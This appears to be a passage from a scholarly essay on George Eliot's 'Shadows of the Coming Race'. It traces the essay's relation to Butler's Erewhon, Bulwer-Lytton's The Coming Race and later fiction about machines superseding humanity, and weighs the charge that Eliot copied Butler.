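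Critics disagree about how much of this Eliot shared. James Buzard, in a 2015 essay that Small discusses, suspects that the narrator, and perhaps Eliot too, would like the horseman with the fowl to ride still faster towards a world without self-important people. Small agrees that the passage is no longer ironic, but she thinks Buzard forgets that it belongs to a comic dialogue. Both speakers exaggerate, enjoy the quarrel and reason poorly. They grumble and snort while discussing the end of human inefficiency, and even the machines of the future give off "effluvia of the laboratory". Small reads the essay as a parody of alarmists and optimists alike, and thinks Eliot foresaw the debate about machines better than the machines themselves.

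The first essay in the book supports her. Its narrator says he has learned to scorn "that scorn of mankind" which grows out of disappointed vanity, so readers already have reason to distrust him when he seems to relish humanity's disappearance. He also says that an idea we refuse to entertain "must have shaped or shadowed itself within us" before we can drive it out, so Buzard could be partly right. Eliot may have felt the attraction of a world without human fuss and given that feeling to a character so that readers could laugh at it.

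Small supports her reading with Kapp's theory of tools as projected organs, which resembles Trost's view of machines. Kapp added that people then use their tools to understand themselves. He owed much to Ludwig Feuerbach, who described God as a projection of human nature in a book that Eliot translated in 1854. Small sees projection in both speakers, since each fills the future with his own hopes or fears. One could say the same of Huxley, who found a model of the mind in a locomotive and a striking clock. Nothing shows that Eliot had read Kapp, so the comparison helps to interpret the essay but is not evidence of its sources.

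Alternatively, Eliot may have meant to reduce automatism to absurdity. Her narrator picks up the theory second-hand, follows it to a planet of speeches that nobody hears, and then abandons it. Lewes had written that the evolution of mind and body does not occur in lifeless things and that nobody would "suppose it to be possible in machines". The narrator supposes exactly that, although Butler had done so before him. Eliot knew Lewes's work well. She prepared the last volumes of his series on the mind for publication after his death. *George Eliot among the Machines* traces how ideas of mind, body and machine entered her thinking, starting from his "Animal Automatism".

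If Eliot meant the essay to refute automatism, its logic fails. Automatism alone does not imply a planet without consciousness, because the machines might also produce consciousness as a by-product. An unpleasant conclusion does not make a theory false either. Huxley had anticipated the objection from unpleasant conclusions at Belfast: "logical consequences are the scarecrows of fools and the beacons of wise men." The essay works better as satire on people who repeat a theory they could not live by.

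Eliot had a detailed case against automatism close at hand in Lewes's book, but the book doesn't show that she accepted his alternative, in which feeling and nervous change are one event. Neither speaker in the essay defends that view. Trost says that machines obey "the mandates of our consciousness", which assumes that consciousness acts, but he never explains how.

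## What does the essay owe to Butler's Erewhon, and where does it stand among early texts on machine succession?

Eliot's essay resembles The Book of the Machines, part of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, closely enough that Butler believed she had copied it. Butler (1835–1902) left Cambridge for New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep, and read *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. Over the next decade he wrote several versions of an argument that machines are evolving, and The Book of the Machines is the longest.

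### Butler's three accounts of machines

Butler published the letter "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper, the *Press*, on 13 June 1863. *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his New Zealand journalism, reprints it. Butler asks what sort of creature will succeed people as rulers of the earth, and answers that people are building it themselves. He argues that machines have developed much faster than animals, and that because people keep the machines that serve them best, usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on animals.

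Butler expects people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thinks the machines will treat people kindly because they will need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. This dependence would end if machines developed reproductive organs of their own, which Butler thinks is a long way off. He still ends by calling for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people cannot do this, they are already slaves.

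Two years later Butler attacked his own letter in the same newspaper. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts") he credits a glass of hot whisky for his inspiration and says the previous correspondent was wrong to treat machines as animals, because they are extra limbs. He calls an umbrella an organ for keeping dry and a train a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once. He also points out that some people own far more limbs than others. Only a rich man can sail to England whenever he likes, so Butler declares the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world has seen.

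*Erewhon* (1872) includes both theories. Its hero reaches a country that has destroyed its machinery, and he translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. Its Erewhonian writer begins with the young earth, a hot ball on which no observer would have expected consciousness to appear. Consciousness did appear, he argues, so a new kind may yet appear in machines. He also describes a plant that closes on flies but ignores raindrops, and a potato that sends its shoots towards a cellar window. If these plants are slightly conscious, advanced machines may be too. If they are not, then conscious people descended from unconscious ancestors, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones.

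In *Erewhon*, Butler has the writer argue that machines can reproduce, even though nobody has seen one steam engine give birth to another. The writer says that a complicated machine is really "a city or society", and that specialised machines breed each of its parts. He adds that flowers need bees to reproduce, and nobody concludes that flowers have no reproductive system.

The last of the three chapters, *The Machines*, explains why people will not stop in time. Steam has allowed the population to grow, and taking it away would be like doubling the population without any more food. The machines will also gain power so gradually, and provide such cheap food and clothing, that most people will accept their rule. The writer refuses to live as a contented domestic animal and wants to destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years. His only serious opponent replies that machines are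 extra limbs, but he too fears that they may make life so easy that people with weak bodies survive and pass on their weakness, until the whole human body is a useless remnant.

Butler gave the writer a foolish reason for his horror. The man cannot bear the thought of anything surpassing his descendants, just as he could not bear to learn that one of his ancestors, a million years ago, was not human. Butler himself believed that people did have such ancestors. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the theory that machines will supplant people "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He put it in the novel to show how a little ingenuity can make nonsense plausible, and his hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity. Some critics thought he was laughing at Darwin, so he had a motive for playing the theory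 down. Still, both Butler and Eliot's narrator disowned their prophecies.

### Comparing the two texts

| | Butler | Eliot |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | The Erewhonian writer thinks machines may develop a new kind. | The narrator expects machines to have none. |
| Reproduction | Many specialised machines make the parts of others. | One machine reproduces itself "by some process of fission or budding". |
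| Human decline | Life becomes easier, so weak bodies survive and have children. | Idleness ruins most people and overwork destroys the rest. |
| Outcome | People live on like domestic animals. | People die out. |
| Remedy | Destroy the machines. | None, apart from a passing wish for fewer inventions. |
| The reply | An opponent says that machines are extra limbs. | Trost says that machines extend the human organism. |

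Butler and Eliot differ most over consciousness, yet Butler had hinted at Eliot's version. After describing a plant that catches flies, the Erewhonian writer asks, "where is the use of consciousness?" He wonders whether thought is a "molecular action", and Eliot's narrator explains his parliament of machines by "molecular adjustments". The Erewhonian writer also suggests that the glory of machines might be to do without language, because silence makes us agreeable to our fellow creatures. Eliot's narrator imagines a planet of mute speeches with nobody left to enjoy the silence. Eliot could have taken the molecular language from Tyndall and the idea that consciousness is useless from Huxley. The joke about silence is harder to trace to a scientist, and it is the closest her essay comes to echoing *Erewhon*.

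Butler's case is stronger than the narrator's in several places. The Erewhonian writer explains why people would keep harmful machines running, which the narrator does not. Reproduction by a whole society of machines is also more plausible than a single machine that buds, since Victorian workshops already used machines to make parts for other machines. Butler also saw that machines, as extra limbs, cost money. Trost talks as if the whole human race owned its machines, and the narrator doesn't ask who owns them, despite worrying about people losing their livelihoods.

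If Eliot consulted *Erewhon* as she wrote, she left out its best arguments. This is slight evidence that she did not copy it, but she may have wanted her narrator to argue badly.

### The accusation

The earliest known accusation that Eliot copied from *Erewhon* came from Butler's friend Eliza Savage, whose judgment of books he trusted. Jones (1919), in *Samuel Butler, Author of Erewhon (1835-1902)*, prints her letter of 24 September 1879. She told Butler that neither she nor anybody else at her club could read *Theophrastus Such*, and that the only readable bit was "a most barefaced crib" from *Erewhon*. She must mean "Shadows", though she does not name the essay or compare any passages.

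Butler came to agree. As evidence, Taylor and Dorin cite in *Babbage Meets Darwin* a notebook entry and a letter of 10 June 1880 from Howard's edition of *The Correspondence of Samuel Butler with His Sister May* (1962). They suspect that Savage gave him the idea, perhaps not for straightforward reasons.

Another dispute had made Butler suspicious by then. In November 1879 Darwin published a translation of a German article about his grandfather Erasmus, whose last sentence ridiculed anyone who wanted to revive Erasmus's theory of evolution. Butler had published a book on that theory in May. Darwin's preface implied that the article was older than the book, but Butler sent for the German original and found that it lacked the sentence. He concluded that Darwin had deliberately concealed the change. Jones learned in 1910 that Darwin had written a sentence admitting the revisions and then struck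 it out by accident. Butler was right that the new passage was a reply to his book, but wrong to suspect a deception. His suspicion of Eliot could likewise have been partly right.

Eliot could have borrowed from *Erewhon*, since she had more than six years to read it before Lewes posted the manuscript of *Impressions* in November 1878. The essay mentions inventions of that year, and Eliot acknowledged a batch of proofs in a letter to her publisher, John Blackwood, on 25 February 1879. *Babbage Meets Darwin* dates the writing of *Impressions* about nine years too early, placing it two years after Lewes began his series on the mind in 1867. That date would mean Eliot finished before *Erewhon* appeared and could have borrowed only from Butler's short early pieces.

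Taylor and Dorin nevertheless argue that she could have reached her ideas without it. She read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication, and she had known the evolutionist Herbert Spencer since the early 1850s. Writers had also imagined machines with offspring before Butler did. In Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), the narrator calls the sight of machines making machines in Manchester "the mystery of mysteries". In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by supposing that boats could breed. Their owners would keep the best boats for each purpose, the rest would wear out or sink, and one simple boat would gradually give rise to skiffs and sloops.

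These precedents explain individual ideas in Eliot's essay better than their combination. Disraeli and Gray do not predict that machines will replace people, and Kapp described tools as projected organs without making them humanity's heirs. *Erewhon* combines machines that breed, human decline and the reply that machines are only extra human limbs. Eliot could have put these ideas together herself, since one tends to suggest the next. For example, anyone who hears that machines will take over is likely to object that they are only tools. But she read widely, and it would be surprising if she had missed a well-known satire on her own subject.

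Butler's *Life and Habit*, published in late 1877, is another possible source. In it he argued that people know best what they no longer notice they know. A practised pianist plays without attending to each note, and Butler thought that a growing embryo likewise repeats what its ancestors learned. He explained in a later preface to *Erewhon* that this idea grew out of his theory of extra limbs. The idea resembles the "unconscious perfection" that Eliot's narrator expects of machines, but Lewes had already pointed out that practised readers hardly notice the letters, so Eliot did not need Butler for it. Butler also did not want to remove consciousness from the world. In an 1880 letter to a friend, which Jones prints, he wrote that every molecule of matter is "full of will and consciousness".

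### Bulwer-Lytton and the title

Eliot took her title from Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race* (1871), in which a traveller goes down a mine and discovers a people who fly on artificial wings, control a powerful force called vril, and use automata as servants. These people will one day come to the surface and replace humanity, whereas in Eliot's essay the machines that serve humanity replace it.

Bulwer-Lytton published the novel anonymously. According to *Underground aliens and the future of humanity in 1871*, it went through eight editions in eighteen months, and a reviewer for *The Examiner* thought it good enough for George Eliot to claim as her own. Eliot later named her essay after it.

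*Erewhon* also appeared anonymously, and many readers took it for Bulwer-Lytton's sequel. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that sales fell by 90 per cent when Butler's name came out two months later. Some people suspected Butler of plagiarising *The Coming Race*. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he replied that he had been in a remote part of Italy and had seen neither the book nor any review of it. After his return he deliberately avoided it until he had sent back his last proofs, and was then surprised by the "many little points of similarity". The Victorian Web treats both novels as responses to Darwin and modern technology, which would account for some of the likeness. Since Butler could have resembled Bulwer-Lytton by coincidence, Eliot's essay could also resemble *Erewhon* without borrowing from it.

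The literary scholar Marc Redfield, whom Taylor and Dorin cite, has asked whether Eliot was deliberately plagiarising "the plagiarist". On this theory, she took her ideas from Butler, who had been accused of plagiarism, and her title from *The Coming Race*, the book he had supposedly copied. Nobody can prove this, but it would suit *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. In an earlier essay in the book, "The Wasp Credited with the Honeycomb", the narrator mocks Euphorion, who believes firmly in private property but thinks that ideas belong to everyone. In "Shadows" the narrator cannot say whose premises he is using, though readers of *Erewhon* could have recognised them as Butler's.

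Taylor and Dorin think it possible, "and perhaps likely", that Eliot was alluding to *Erewhon*. Her title makes allusion more plausible than theft. It recalls Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race*, which readers had confused with *Erewhon*, and a writer trying to hide a debt to Butler would be unlikely to choose it.

### Other machine successors

Marshall's "Ye Machine" is about a decade older than Eliot's essay, but Eliot is unlikely to have known it, because it went unpublished until 1994. In it Marshall worked out how a machine could learn, which Eliot's narrator takes for granted. Whenever two of its wheels turn together, Marshall's machine links them with a loose band. Each repetition tightens the band, until one wheel can turn the other, much as one idea calls up another in a person. With enough of these links, Marshall thought, a machine might discover laws unknown to people and dig its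 own coal in places where nobody knew of any.

A novelist who signed himself W. Grove also wrote about machines that reproduce and turn against humanity. In *A Mexican Mystery* (1888), a locomotive acquires a mind of its own, and in the sequel, *The Wreck of a World* (1889), the revolt spreads to machines in general. Grove's machines are hostile to humans, while Eliot's displace humans without being aware of them.

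Taylor and Dorin follow the theme into the twentieth century in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*. E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, described people decaying underground in the care of a machine in "The Machine Stops" (1909). In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the manufacturers leave feelings out of their robots because they consider them superfluous, as Eliot's narrator considered consciousness. The robots revolt after a scientist restores some of those feelings.

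S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929) has the ending most like Eliot's. Its machines learn to do without human attendants, then design their own offspring, and humanity becomes extinct. Wright presents this as the next stage of evolution, which only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented. Butler's first letter had proposed that people destroy the machinery on purpose.

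Butler became the standard reference for fears that machines would replace humanity. In 1951, when Alan Turing discussed the possibility of machines taking control, he referred to *Erewhon* and did not mention Eliot. *Erewhon* was Butler's best-known book for most of his life, whereas Eliot's essay appeared near the end of a book that many admirers of her novels never read.

Historians of self-reproducing machines have since given Eliot more attention. *Babbage Meets Darwin* gives her a section of her own, after Butler and Marshall, as one of three authors who wrote at length about evolving machines in the twenty years after *On the Origin of Species*. Small reread the essay in 2020 in light of modern arguments about AI.

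Readers worried about AI also found the essay on their own. The person who posted it on LessWrong as *Shadows of the Coming Race (1879)* had read *Middlemarch* and *Adam Bede* without suspecting that Eliot thought about such things. This reader was most impressed by the dispute over how long machines would remain servants. In a comment, another admirer, who had translated the essay into Spanish, traced it to Bulwer-Lytton.
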